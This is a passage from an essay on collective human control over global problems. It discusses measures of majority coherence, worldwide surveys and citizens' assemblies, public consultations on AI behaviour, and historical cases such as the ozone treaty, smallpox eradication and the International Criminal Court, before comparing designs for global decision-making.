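To measure coherence, they check whether majority preferences form a cycle or, across many issues, how often they do. For substantive agreement they use an index of fragmentation, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of first choices. The index is roughly a count of equal-sized camps: it is 1 if everyone has the same favourite and 3 if three options each get a third of the first choices. For meta-agreement they use proximity to single-peakedness, which is the share of the population in the largest subgroup whose rankings all fit one line. List and colleagues also measured this in the Deliberative Polls. With three options its minimum is two thirds, so 0.75 is a low score.

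Here are three imaginary populations, each divided among the rankings from the climate example.

| *x*, *y*, *z* | *y*, *z*, *x* | *z*, *x*, *y* | Majority result | Fragmentation | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | Cycle | 2.90 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 51% | 24% | *y* wins | 2.63 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 52% | 8% | *y* wins | 2.29 | 0.92 |

In the population with shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, *x* beats *y* by 65 to 35, *y* beats *z* by 75 to 25, and *z* beats *x* by 60 to 40. The squared shares, 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, add up to 0.345, and 1 divided by 0.345 is about 2.9. Any two blocs have preferences that are single-peaked along some line, but the third bloc's preferences are not single-peaked along that line. The largest single-peaked subgroup is therefore the two biggest blocs, or 75 per cent of the people.

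With shares of 40, 52 and 8 per cent, *y* beats *x* by 52 to 48 and *z* by 92 to 8. The squared shares now add up to 0.4368, so the index falls to about 2.3. 92 per cent of the people fit one line.

The population with shares of 25, 51 and 24 per cent illustrates why List and Koenig-Archibugi say that a consistent majority does not prove cohesion. They imagine that the bloc favouring *y* grows faster than the others until it contains more than half of the world's people. The majority's preferences are then that bloc's preferences, so they cannot form a cycle. But proximity has risen only from 0.75 to 0.76. The blocs still understand the issue in three incompatible ways, and it may be no easier to get them to act.

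Even a high score can mislead. A bloc of 8 per cent of the world's population, about 640 million people, barely affects the measure but could include a state able to wreck the policy. The United States, for example, has only about 4 per cent. A population can also agree perfectly on what an issue is about and still be close to civil war. Suppose 45 per cent of a region's people want independence, 45 per cent want full union with the rest of the country, and 10 per cent want autonomy, which everyone else ranks second. Proximity is 1, and autonomy beats each alternative by 55 to 45, but both large camps may prefer to fight. List and Koenig-Archibugi compare their measures to a simple medical test, which can support a diagnosis without proving it.

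### What surveys have asked the world

Running the test on humanity would require asking a representative sample of the world's people to rank the same rival policies. In 2009, List and Koenig-Archibugi noted that even national polls were rarely designed to reveal cycles. In their case study of the negotiations that created the International Criminal Court, they had to treat governments' positions as a rough guide to citizens' views. Those positions are a very rough guide because only about half of the world's states are democracies.

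The World Values Survey has long asked people in much of the world to choose the most important and second most important of four aims for their country: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. The first choices are enough to calculate fragmentation. But respondents don't rank the other two aims, and all four concern their own country rather than the world.

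Recent surveys on AI cover many countries but ask mostly about feelings and expectations. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey, also of 37 countries, that found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

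The Gallup and Pew findings are compatible, since someone can like using AI and still expect it to take people's jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI were nearly equal worldwide, and often felt by the same people. Someone who feels both might want stricter regulation, slower development or no change. We therefore can't tell from these surveys whether humanity has a coherent preference about who should control AI, or even whether most people have one.

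*Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre et al., 2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. But on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would give the money. Members of this population seem to have a common aim without knowing that they share it. Many people contribute only if they expect others to, so telling them the true figure might lead more of them to contribute.

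The harder question is who should pay. In *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies*, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025) asked Europeans and Americans about a worldwide cap on emissions that would share its revenue equally among all adults. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, although it would leave the average person in their countries worse off. This is encouraging, because majority cycles are most likely when a group divides costs. But respondents judged only one division, and finding a cycle would have required offering them several.

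Earth4All's *Global Survey 2026* (2026) covered 22,000 people across the G20 and found that people want their economies transformed but no longer trust their governments to do it. Earth4All campaigns for such a transformation, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. If the finding is right, though, a shared wish for change may achieve little, because people distrust the only institutions now able to act on it.

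### An assembly drawn from the whole world

Surveys record what people think before they have heard much about an issue. Citizens' assemblies come closer to measuring the ability that List and Koenig-Archibugi want to test, because they can show what people might think after hearing more. In 2021, the Global Assembly brought together 100 randomly selected people from around the world to ask how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis. They met for 68 hours over eleven weeks and issued a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report*.

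A second assembly, on food and climate, met online from 17 January to 14 March 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how the organisers chose the assembly's 105 members. An algorithm picked points on a world map according to population, with slightly more in regions that climate change threatens. Local organisations looked for possible members around each point, and the organisers chose the members from those people. The members met for fourteen three-hour sessions, in groups arranged by time zone. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains that each member was paid and had a local host to help with translation and practical problems.

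The question was what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while humanity tackles climate change. The members agreed on 22 "calls to action", each with at least 85 per cent support. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), written by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisers, describes some of them. The members called for at least three quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable methods rather than output, and for governments to protect forests while phasing down industrial animal farming. Support for the second proposal moved by 29 percentage points during the assembly, including among people from livestock-farming communities.

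Such large majorities limit how far a group can contradict itself, as do the supermajority rules that List and Pettit discuss. If every member is consistent and each call has 85 per cent support, no six calls can contradict one another, though seven could. The assembly thus achieved a good deal of coherence, but had to leave out whatever fewer people would accept.

It is much less clear that the other eight billion people would have agreed. There was about one member for every 76 million people, and most countries had none. Even a perfect random sample of 105 can be wrong by about ten percentage points either way on an evenly divided question. Wilson writes that nobody engineered the shift on animal farming, but it is impossible to tell from the figure alone how much of it came from the evidence, the moderators or hearing farmers describe their lives. A different set of experts might have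 moved people less, or towards a different view.

Nobody had to act on the assembly's 22 calls. In November 2025, Brazil's presidency of the COP30 climate summit had promised citizens a "direct, formal role" in international climate policy, according to PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025). The next summit, held in Turkey a year later, devoted its first day to food, agriculture and health. Gustin (2026) reports in *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems* that it ended with little action on food systems. Governments also failed to agree on the summit's main text, the proposed Antalya Pact. Paul (2026) attributes this to deep divisions over fossil fuels, finance and a just transition in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*. The governments may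 well have failed for reasons unconnected with the assembly, but they could ignore its calls without giving any reason, which is hard to reconcile with a formal role in policy.

The European Union has stronger institutions than the world does, but its citizens' panels also only advise. When a panel on democratic resilience finished in November 2026, the European Commission "welcomed" its recommendations (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

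### Asking the public about AI

AI companies and non-profits have tried several ways of consulting large numbers of people about how AI should behave. The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations. It also worked with Anthropic on *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which members of the public wrote principles for a chatbot. Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI using the Deliberative Poll method, and OpenAI ran a project called *Collective Alignment*.

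| Project | Who took part | What they did | Who decided what to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people a round, in dozens of countries | Answered questions and voted on one another's answers | No one in particular |
| *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed principles and voted for or against them | Anthropic |
| Community Forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discussed proposals for chatbots and rated them | Meta |
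| *Collective Alignment*, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Ranked four possible replies to each request | OpenAI |

These projects found a fair amount of agreement. About half of the principles the Americans chose overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. Participants in Meta's forum were mostly willing to accept chatbots that behave like people, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. OpenAI reported that its participants largely agreed with the existing rules for its models, and it changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

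OpenAI collected full rankings, which the test for a demos requires. One could check them for cycles and measure how closely they fit a single line. But participants ranked a chatbot's replies, and different participants saw different requests. At best, the rankings would show whether people share a way of judging how a machine should talk. The ratings from Meta's forum can also be turned into rankings, much as Song did with the scores that Germans gave their politicians, though this makes sense only for competing proposals. We learn less from votes for or against separate principles, because a person can approve of both honesty and kindness without saying which should take priority when they conflict.

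In each of the three company projects, the company chose the topic and decided what to do with the answers. The companies did not use these projects to ask the public whether they should build the system at all, or to give the public the power to stop one. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026 to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, published recommendations in July for the next UN dialogue on the subject. In September it was working on a design for community assemblies.

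### The dispute over a global demos

Critics of worldwide democracy doubt that better consultation would solve the problem. Miller argues that democracy needs "sufficient convergence of interests and belief" among participants, as well as mutual trust and some sympathy. Kymlicka holds that national and linguistic units are "the best and perhaps the only sort of forum" for politics in which people really participate and deliberate. Most people can follow an argument or notice an evasion far better in their own language.

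Interpreters can overcome some of this. In 2009, a Deliberative Poll called Europolis brought 348 people from all 27 countries of the European Union to Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change, with interpretation into about twenty languages. The food assembly worked across more than sixty countries and territories. But these were small, well-supported groups meeting for a limited time. Translation does not supply the shared newspapers, parties and old quarrels that help a national public understand a proposal before anyone explains it.

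The sceptics often summarise their case as "no global demos, no global democracy", a slogan adapted from arguments about the European Union. Valentini finds four claims in it: that global democracy is undesirable, that it is infeasible now, that it will always be infeasible, and that reaching it would require morally unacceptable sacrifices. She accepts only that it is infeasible now.

Valentini's example is an imaginary organisation that manages the climate by democratic vote. Rising seas are about to submerge Bangladesh and the Maldives, and the members vote that polluters should bear the burden, which obliges the United States to admit millions of refugees. She thinks such a vote is almost unimaginable today, and that the United States would probably refuse to comply if it happened. The majority here could be perfectly coherent, but members are unwilling to accept losing a vote, and the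 measures of cohesion do not capture this directly.

She then argues that the obstacles may not be permanent. Large democracies already work although most of their citizens are strangers who feel little for one another, and a jobless Spaniard may have more sympathy for a jobless American than for a Spanish banker. Canada and India each unite people of many languages and religions. Voters could not master world politics in detail, but they already rely on parties to simplify national politics, which they do not master either. Parties could perhaps do the same for world politics, since members of the European Parliament have tended to vote with their party rather than their country.

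The argument about moral cost draws on Thomas Nagel. Peoples have often formed by uniting against a ruler who oppressed them all, which suggests that a global people would first need a global tyrant. Valentini replies that a people can form in other ways. Daniel Deudney has argued that communities able to destroy one another have repeatedly joined under a common government out of fear, and nuclear weapons give the whole world the same reason to unite.

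Valentini sets a low standard for these replies, since she thinks an ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, its downsides are acceptable and nobody has shown it to be unattainable. She defends this standard by pointing out that when slavery was everywhere, nobody could have proved that a society without it was feasible. That is a good reason not to give up on an ideal, but it offers little to someone who wants humanity to make decisions about AI in the next few years, because she also thinks worldwide democracy needs trust, shared principles and a stronger international rule of law before it can work.

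Her refugee example has a further difficulty. Many Americans vote against a tax and pay it anyway, partly because they accept the system and partly because the state can make them. But no one could make the United States admit the refugees. So the imaginary organisation might fail even if the world's people trusted one another a good deal, because it has no power to enforce their decisions.

Terry Macdonald, in *Democratizing Global 'Bodies Politic'*, argues that democratic theorists focus too much on finding the right population and should also consider public power, meaning the capacity of institutions to govern. This power has its own sources, and a suitable group of people wanting something is not enough to create it. On this view, the boundaries of a democratic body should depend partly on what its institutions can do. Macdonald concludes that this favours many overlapping institutions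 over a single global one.

On this approach, the people affected by AI might share control of whichever bodies can inspect and stop AI systems, and a different set of people might control fisheries. This would be much easier for humanity than becoming one demos for every purpose. But it brings back the problem of consistency, since a climate body could vote for a tax on imports that a trade body had already forbidden, and neither would have the authority to settle the conflict.

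## What past worldwide decisions show

Governments have already set up a few single-purpose institutions that cover nearly everyone on Earth, and people who say that humanity has acted usually have one of these in mind. For each case, we can ask who noticed the problem, who decided what to do, whom the decision bound, and what changed. We can also ask whether anyone could revise the decision later, and whether it would have survived if one great power had refused to take part.

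### The ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause many more skin cancers. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that required little of them beyond studying the problem and cooperating. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third.

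CFC manufacturers had resisted controls for years. DuPont, the largest, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new American restrictions seemed unlikely and nobody would have paid extra for a substitute. In 1986 it supported international limits. European firms suspected that their American competitors were ahead in developing substitutes and wanted rules that would give the American firms an advantage. The United States pushed for cuts of up to 95 per cent, the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, and they settled on a 50 per cent cut.

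The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally required each member to cut its use of the main CFCs to 80 per cent of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50 per cent from mid-1998 (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 2*). The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. States that together used more than a third could therefore have blocked it by not ratifying.

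The treaty's most unusual feature is its rule for tightening targets. At least every four years, the members review the controls with the help of expert panels. If they want deeper cuts, they first try to reach a consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can impose the cuts on every member, including those who voted against. In 1987 the two thirds also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption, which favoured the biggest users. The current rule instead requires a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, a proposal needs 100 votes in all, but it fails if 25 of the others oppose it, even if every developing country supports it.

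The members soon used this power. In London in June 1990, they agreed to replace the 50 per cent reduction target for CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the agreed cuts, which took effect the following March. In 1992 the members brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that this change bound every member. They reached these decisions by consensus, but a government that knows others can outvote it has a reason to compromise.

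A member that dislikes a decision can still leave, by giving a year's notice once it has been under the CFC controls for four years. It would then face the treaty's restrictions on members' trade in the controlled substances with non-members. China and India stayed out at first, partly because substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members agreed that richer countries would pay poorer countries' extra costs of compliance through a fund, and China and India both joined within about two years. Every country has now ratified the ozone treaties, according to the foreword to the Ozone Secretariat's (2018) handbook.

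The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) measures the Antarctic hole by the mass of ozone missing from it. In 2025 the missing mass peaked at 36.7 million tons, 27 per cent below the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the atmosphere and oceans, reports that weather caused a greater loss in 2026 but that the long-term recovery is still on track. A UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

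### Humanity's control, or a few states' interests

Chin and colleagues attribute to humanity a control loop in which "we" sensed that the ozone layer was thinning, decided to ban CFCs and carried out the ban.

Another account holds that a few states and companies acted in their own interest. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein reports an American government estimate that the United States would gain about $1.3 trillion from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, at a cost of about $21 billion. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont came to see a ban as a chance to sell more profitable chemicals. If the estimate and the argument are both right, the most powerful participants had reason to support limits on CFCs with little regard for humanity as a whole.

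Self-interest explains well why the treaty came into being, but it does not rule out control. A driver who steers home because she wants her dinner still controls the car. DuPont's interest in substitutes also depended partly on regulation, since it had dropped its research when it expected none.

A better test is what happens when something goes wrong. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of this banned gas had been rising for several years. Governments' production figures did not show the increase. Scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The loop of monitoring and correction had worked on a problem its designers had not specifically foreseen.

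The treaty's members meet regularly and have a procedure for deciding, a record of past decisions and a way to find out whether these are working. Together they come close to meeting Pettit's requirements for a group agent, though one with a very narrow purpose. But the members are governments, and Soviet citizens, for example, came under the treaty through a government they could not vote out. Chin and colleagues' "we" therefore fairly describes who benefited, but not who decided.

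The loop also needs maintenance. The WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The treaty's definitions are another weakness, because they exclude CFCs that factories use up in making other chemicals. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that emissions of some of these CFCs are larger than expected.

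### Smallpox

Smallpox was already a well-known disease, and it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. The first campaign had little money. In 1966 the World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, narrowly approved the budget for a more intensive campaign. Health workers found that instead of vaccinating everybody, they could search for cases, vaccinate the people around each one, and check whether the outbreak had stopped. The last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

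The eradication of smallpox is an even clearer case of control than the ozone layer, because the campaign had one goal and achieved it completely. It had no power to make governments let its teams in. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. Rich countries had a strong interest in its success because they could stop vaccinating once the disease was gone, which saved them far more every year than they had spent on the campaign.

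Scott Barrett points out in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that eradication depends on the weakest link, since one country that still has the disease can reinfect all the others. A single large country could therefore have defeated the campaign. The campaign needed China to eliminate smallpox even though Communist China did not take part in the WHO, or vote there, until 1972. By then it had eliminated the disease by itself.

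The historian Paul Greenough (1995) documented how, towards the end of the smallpox campaign in South Asia, some teams entered homes and vaccinated people by force. The World Health Assembly has less power over the remaining virus than it had over the disease. The United States and Russia hold the last known stocks. In 1996 the Assembly recommended that they destroy these by 1999, but it has kept postponing the date.

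### Kyoto and Paris

Scientists noticed global warming early enough, and governments received the first full UN assessment of it in 1990. In 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which Chin and colleagues cite as an agreement by "a large proportion of humanity". It set binding limits only for industrialised countries, which were to cut their combined emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012.

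The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify. The remaining 64 per cent included Russia's 17 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after gaining European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada later fell far behind its target and left. Most of the countries that stayed met their targets, helped by bought emissions credits and the collapse of Soviet industry, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

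In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments tried almost the opposite approach. Nearly every state joined. Each sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but is not legally obliged to meet it. The agreement has survived two American withdrawals, largely because it requires so little of its members. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments met their targets. Both figures exceed the agreement's limit of "well below" 2°C, though both are lower than the projections made in 2015.

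The UN climate conferences have never agreed on a voting rule, so they work by consensus, and a few determined governments can stop a decision such as the Antalya Pact. Carbon dioxide is also harder to cut than CFCs were, because it comes from nearly every part of the economy, while only a small number of companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes. Even with a voting rule, the United States would probably have left if a two-thirds majority had ordered it in 1997 to halve its emissions.

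### A court for the worst crimes

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Several attempts to create such a court failed during the Cold War. In 1991 the UN General Assembly asked its legal experts to work on a draft, and governments discussed it from 1995. List and Koenig-Archibugi identify three blocs in these talks. The "like-minded" states wanted a strong court that could act without permission from the UN Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. The "conservative" states feared that great powers would use a court against weaker countries, so they preferred a weak court or none. The "restrictive" states wanted the Security Council to decide which cases the court could take.

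| Bloc | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | Strong | Subordinate to the Council | Weak |
| Conservative | Weak | Strong | Subordinate to the Council |
| Restrictive | Subordinate to the Council | Weak | Strong |

If no bloc had a majority, most delegates would have preferred a strong court to a subordinate one, a subordinate court to a weak one, and a weak court to a strong one. This is a majority cycle, but part of it is inferred. Delegates usually stated only their first choice, so List and Koenig-Archibugi reconstructed the second and third choices from the arguments delegates gave.

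Yet in Rome in July 1998, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute this mostly to discussion. The like-minded states made little use of threats or rewards and organised regional conferences to persuade others. A coalition that grew to more than 800 non-governmental organisations gave small delegations legal advice, free translations and information about other governments' views. The conference chair also helped by offering a single package with some concessions to the doubters. Delegates declined to consider late amendments from India and the United States, so they never voted on the three options in pairs.

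This shows that a divided group of states can reach a decision, but it is weaker evidence that discussion made them see the issue in the same way. According to List and Koenig-Archibugi, the strong court won mainly because states that had not taken a clear position came to support it. The conservative and restrictive states may have kept their original rankings, and measured cohesion would still have risen. For example, if all 120 supporters ranked the options as the like-minded bloc did, and the other 28 governments split evenly between the other two rankings, 91 per cent of all the governments would fit a common line.

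That figure does not show who the other 9 per cent might be. The United States and China voted against the court, and neither has joined. Russia and India are not members either, and more than half of the world's people live in non-member countries. The court had 125 members when Ukraine joined in January 2025. Burundi had left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary gave notice in June 2025, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving too.

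The International Criminal Court has survived the refusal of several great powers to join, but it depends on governments to arrest people. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, and Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024. A state's commitment can outlast its membership if a later government is willing to honour it. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but in 2025 it handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte for alleged crimes committed while it was still a member.

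### Autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Experts have two years to prepare a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

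The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide everything by consensus. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Binding rules nevertheless had broad support. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

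If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its members, more than the two thirds that the ozone treaty requires. Under that treaty's voting rule they might have got their mandate quickly, but Russia and the United States could then have refused to sign any resulting agreement. The supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s after it failed to ban anti-personnel landmines. More than 160 states joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared a Russian attack.

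Countries that stayed outside the ozone treaty lost trade and gained very little. Arms control differs because a country may gain a great deal by keeping a weapon its enemies have given up. Chin and colleagues warn that each side can use the other's possible weapons to justify its own, until everyone is in more danger. A majority vote cannot end such a race unless the states in it can also check on one another and have a reason to comply.

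### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Whom it binds | How states can revise it | If one great power refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Every state | A qualified majority can tighten existing controls for all | Serious at the start; costly for the refuser later |
| Smallpox campaign | No state by law | The World Health Assembly could change its plans and budget | It fails, unless that power eliminates the disease itself |
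| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised states that ratified it | New targets bind only states that accept them | It took effect without the United States but achieved much less |
| Paris Agreement | Nearly every state, each with its own target | New targets every five years | It continues, with a smaller effect |
| International Criminal Court | Its members, and people accused of crimes on their territory | Members can amend its statute | It continues but has trouble arresting people |
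| Autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | By consensus | Nothing can be agreed under the convention |

People choose famous cases partly because they worked, so the table is weak evidence that good rules produce good results. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues brought together 224 studies covering a much wider range of cases. They found that treaties on trade and finance generally had the intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed to help. Some treaties may also look more successful than they are because they require what governments were going to do anyway.

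The six decisions differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a voting rule by comparing them. A comparison within the ozone treaty is a little fairer. Members can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers by passing a decision that binds everyone, and the London cuts took effect in about eight months. To cover a new family of gases, they need an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. In 2009, governments first proposed one for hydrofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes that strongly warm the climate. They adopted it in Kigali in 2016, and it took effect in 2019. The binding decision took effect much faster, though the new gases also raised harder questions about cost.

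Governments' votes are a poor guide to what people want, because many governments are unelected and because each country's vote counts equally, whatever its population. In Rome, China's vote counted no more than a tiny country's. The closest thing to direct evidence that List and Koenig-Archibugi cite is a 2007 poll in twelve countries, where majorities in every one said the Security Council should have the right to authorise force to prevent genocide and similar abuses. But someone who agrees with that could favour a strong court, a court under the Council or no court at all.

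## The decision procedures that collective human control would need

The governments in the ozone treaty could notice and correct mistakes, but many of the people they acted for could not remove them from power. The 105 people who discussed food and climate in 2026 came from all over the world, but nobody had to follow their decisions. Each group had only some of what collective control needs.

Defining control as influence that reliably moves an outcome towards what its holder seeks suggests the full set of procedures a group would need to hold it. The group needs a way to settle who belongs to it. To seek anything, it needs a way to choose its questions and combine its members' answers into one. To move the outcome, it must be able to bind members who disagree. To move it reliably, the group must be able to find out what its decisions led to and change those decisions. And if humanity is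 to hold the control, rather than a committee acting in its name, people must be able to control the committee.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A rule of membership | Nobody can say whose wishes count | People cannot vote on who may vote until they know who the voters are |
| A way to set the agenda | Whoever orders the questions picks the answer | The three judges, whose verdict changed with the order of the votes |
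| An aggregation procedure that gives consistent answers | The group contradicts itself or goes round in circles | The theorems of Arrow and of List and Pettit |
| Power to bind those who disagree | A minority undoes the decision | Hauser and colleagues' experiment with shared pools |
| Information about results | Failures go unnoticed | Chin and colleagues' control loop; the discovery of illegal CFC emissions |
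| A way to revise decisions | The group is stuck with its mistakes | The same control loop; the ozone treaty's rule for tightening targets |
| Members' control over the body | The body has control and its members do not | Pettit's theory of popular control |

The power to bind has the best experimental support, because Hauser and colleagues tested it directly. The need for consistency rests on proofs, but applies only to groups that act on several connected questions. No experiment could establish that members must control the body, since that depends on what people mean by governing themselves and why they value it.

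*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit 2019) argues that a state's use of power is justified if its citizens share equally in controlling it. Pettit holds that citizens who object to a law of such a state should contest it within the system, through elections, courts, the media, demonstrations or civil disobedience. A collective body that binds people to decisions they opposed therefore has to give them ways to contest those decisions without overthrowing it.

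### People who do not exist yet

Most of the people a decision about AI or the climate will affect may not have been born yet. Somebody can represent them, as Hobbes said an overseer can represent a bridge. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and a world parliament could reserve seats for members who speak for the people of 2100. But only living people could choose or dismiss these representatives. A child whose guardian wastes her inheritance can sue when she grows up, but the people of 2100 will not be able to vote, object or sue until long after the decision is made.

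A representative also cannot simply vote for whatever they forecast later people will want, because those wants depend partly on the decision. People who grow up with AI companions may approve of them, while people who grow up without them may find the idea repellent. Both forecasts could be correct, so the representative cannot use them to choose which world to create.

Like future people, later players in Hauser's experiment had no vote and depended on the goodwill of earlier ones. Living people can show future people the same goodwill, and can also leave them procedures that still work and decisions that are still open. This favours choices that later people can undo, and counts against entrenching even a wise rule so deeply that nobody can repeal it, since later people would then be bound by the decisions of the dead.

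### Four designs

A world parliament would come closest to what democracies do at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. David Held and Daniele Archibugi want an elected assembly and international courts alongside existing states, and there is a long-running campaign for a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations. Others want a full world government that can coerce states. An assembly of 700 would have one member for about every 12 million people, so each voter would have a very small share of control.

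The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that the citizens of about 200 states would have to accept being continually outvoted by more than a billion Chinese and a billion Indians. His objection assumes that people would vote in national blocs. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi (2019) analysed opinion polls representing 86 per cent of the world's population and found that policy preferences differ no more worldwide than they do within some countries. Their finding is a good answer to the claim that humanity is too diverse, but it doesn't address Nye's worry about whether people would accept being outvoted.

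A treaty body that decides by qualified majority already exists for the ozone layer. Its strength is that governments "pool" their authority, so a large majority can override a few objectors. If they only delegated authority, each state would keep a veto. But the body fails to give members control, because many of the governments are unelected, and even an elected government cannot fully control the officials of an international body, who gain some room to act on their own.

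A randomly chosen assembly could instead draft proposals and put them to a vote of everyone. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen at random recommended in 2017 that the country end its constitutional ban on abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. This method lets a cross-section of the public shape the agenda, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle when the only options are yes and no. But the Irish state organised the vote, counted it honestly and changed the law afterwards. In a worldwide vote, nobody could do this in a country whose rulers refused. The results of separate referendums can also contradict one another, and an assembly that has disbanded cannot resolve the conflict or check whether its proposal worked.

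The last design has no central body. Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of self-governing republics in 1795, and John Rawls and Robert Keohane have defended later versions. Each democracy governs itself and cooperates through agreements that it can leave. Citizens keep whatever control they have at home, but the design leaves out everyone who lives under a dictatorship, and the democracies can adopt incompatible policies. Michael Zürn adds that voters still put national issues first, so their governments will tend to neglect shared problems.

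| Requirement | World parliament | Treaty body | Random assembly and referendums | Linked democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Everyone | Governments | Everyone, where rulers allow the vote | Citizens of democracies |
| Agenda | Parties and committees | Governments and their experts | The assembly | Each state for itself |
| Consistent answers | Possible, if it revisits conflicting votes | Possible within one subject | Doubtful across separate votes | None in common |
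| Binding power | Fails without force of its own | Lasts until a state leaves | Fails | Fails |
| Information | Depends on access to each country | Good, if inspectors get in | Poor once the assembly ends | Uneven |
| Revision | A new vote | A new qualified majority | A new referendum, which is slow | Each state alone |
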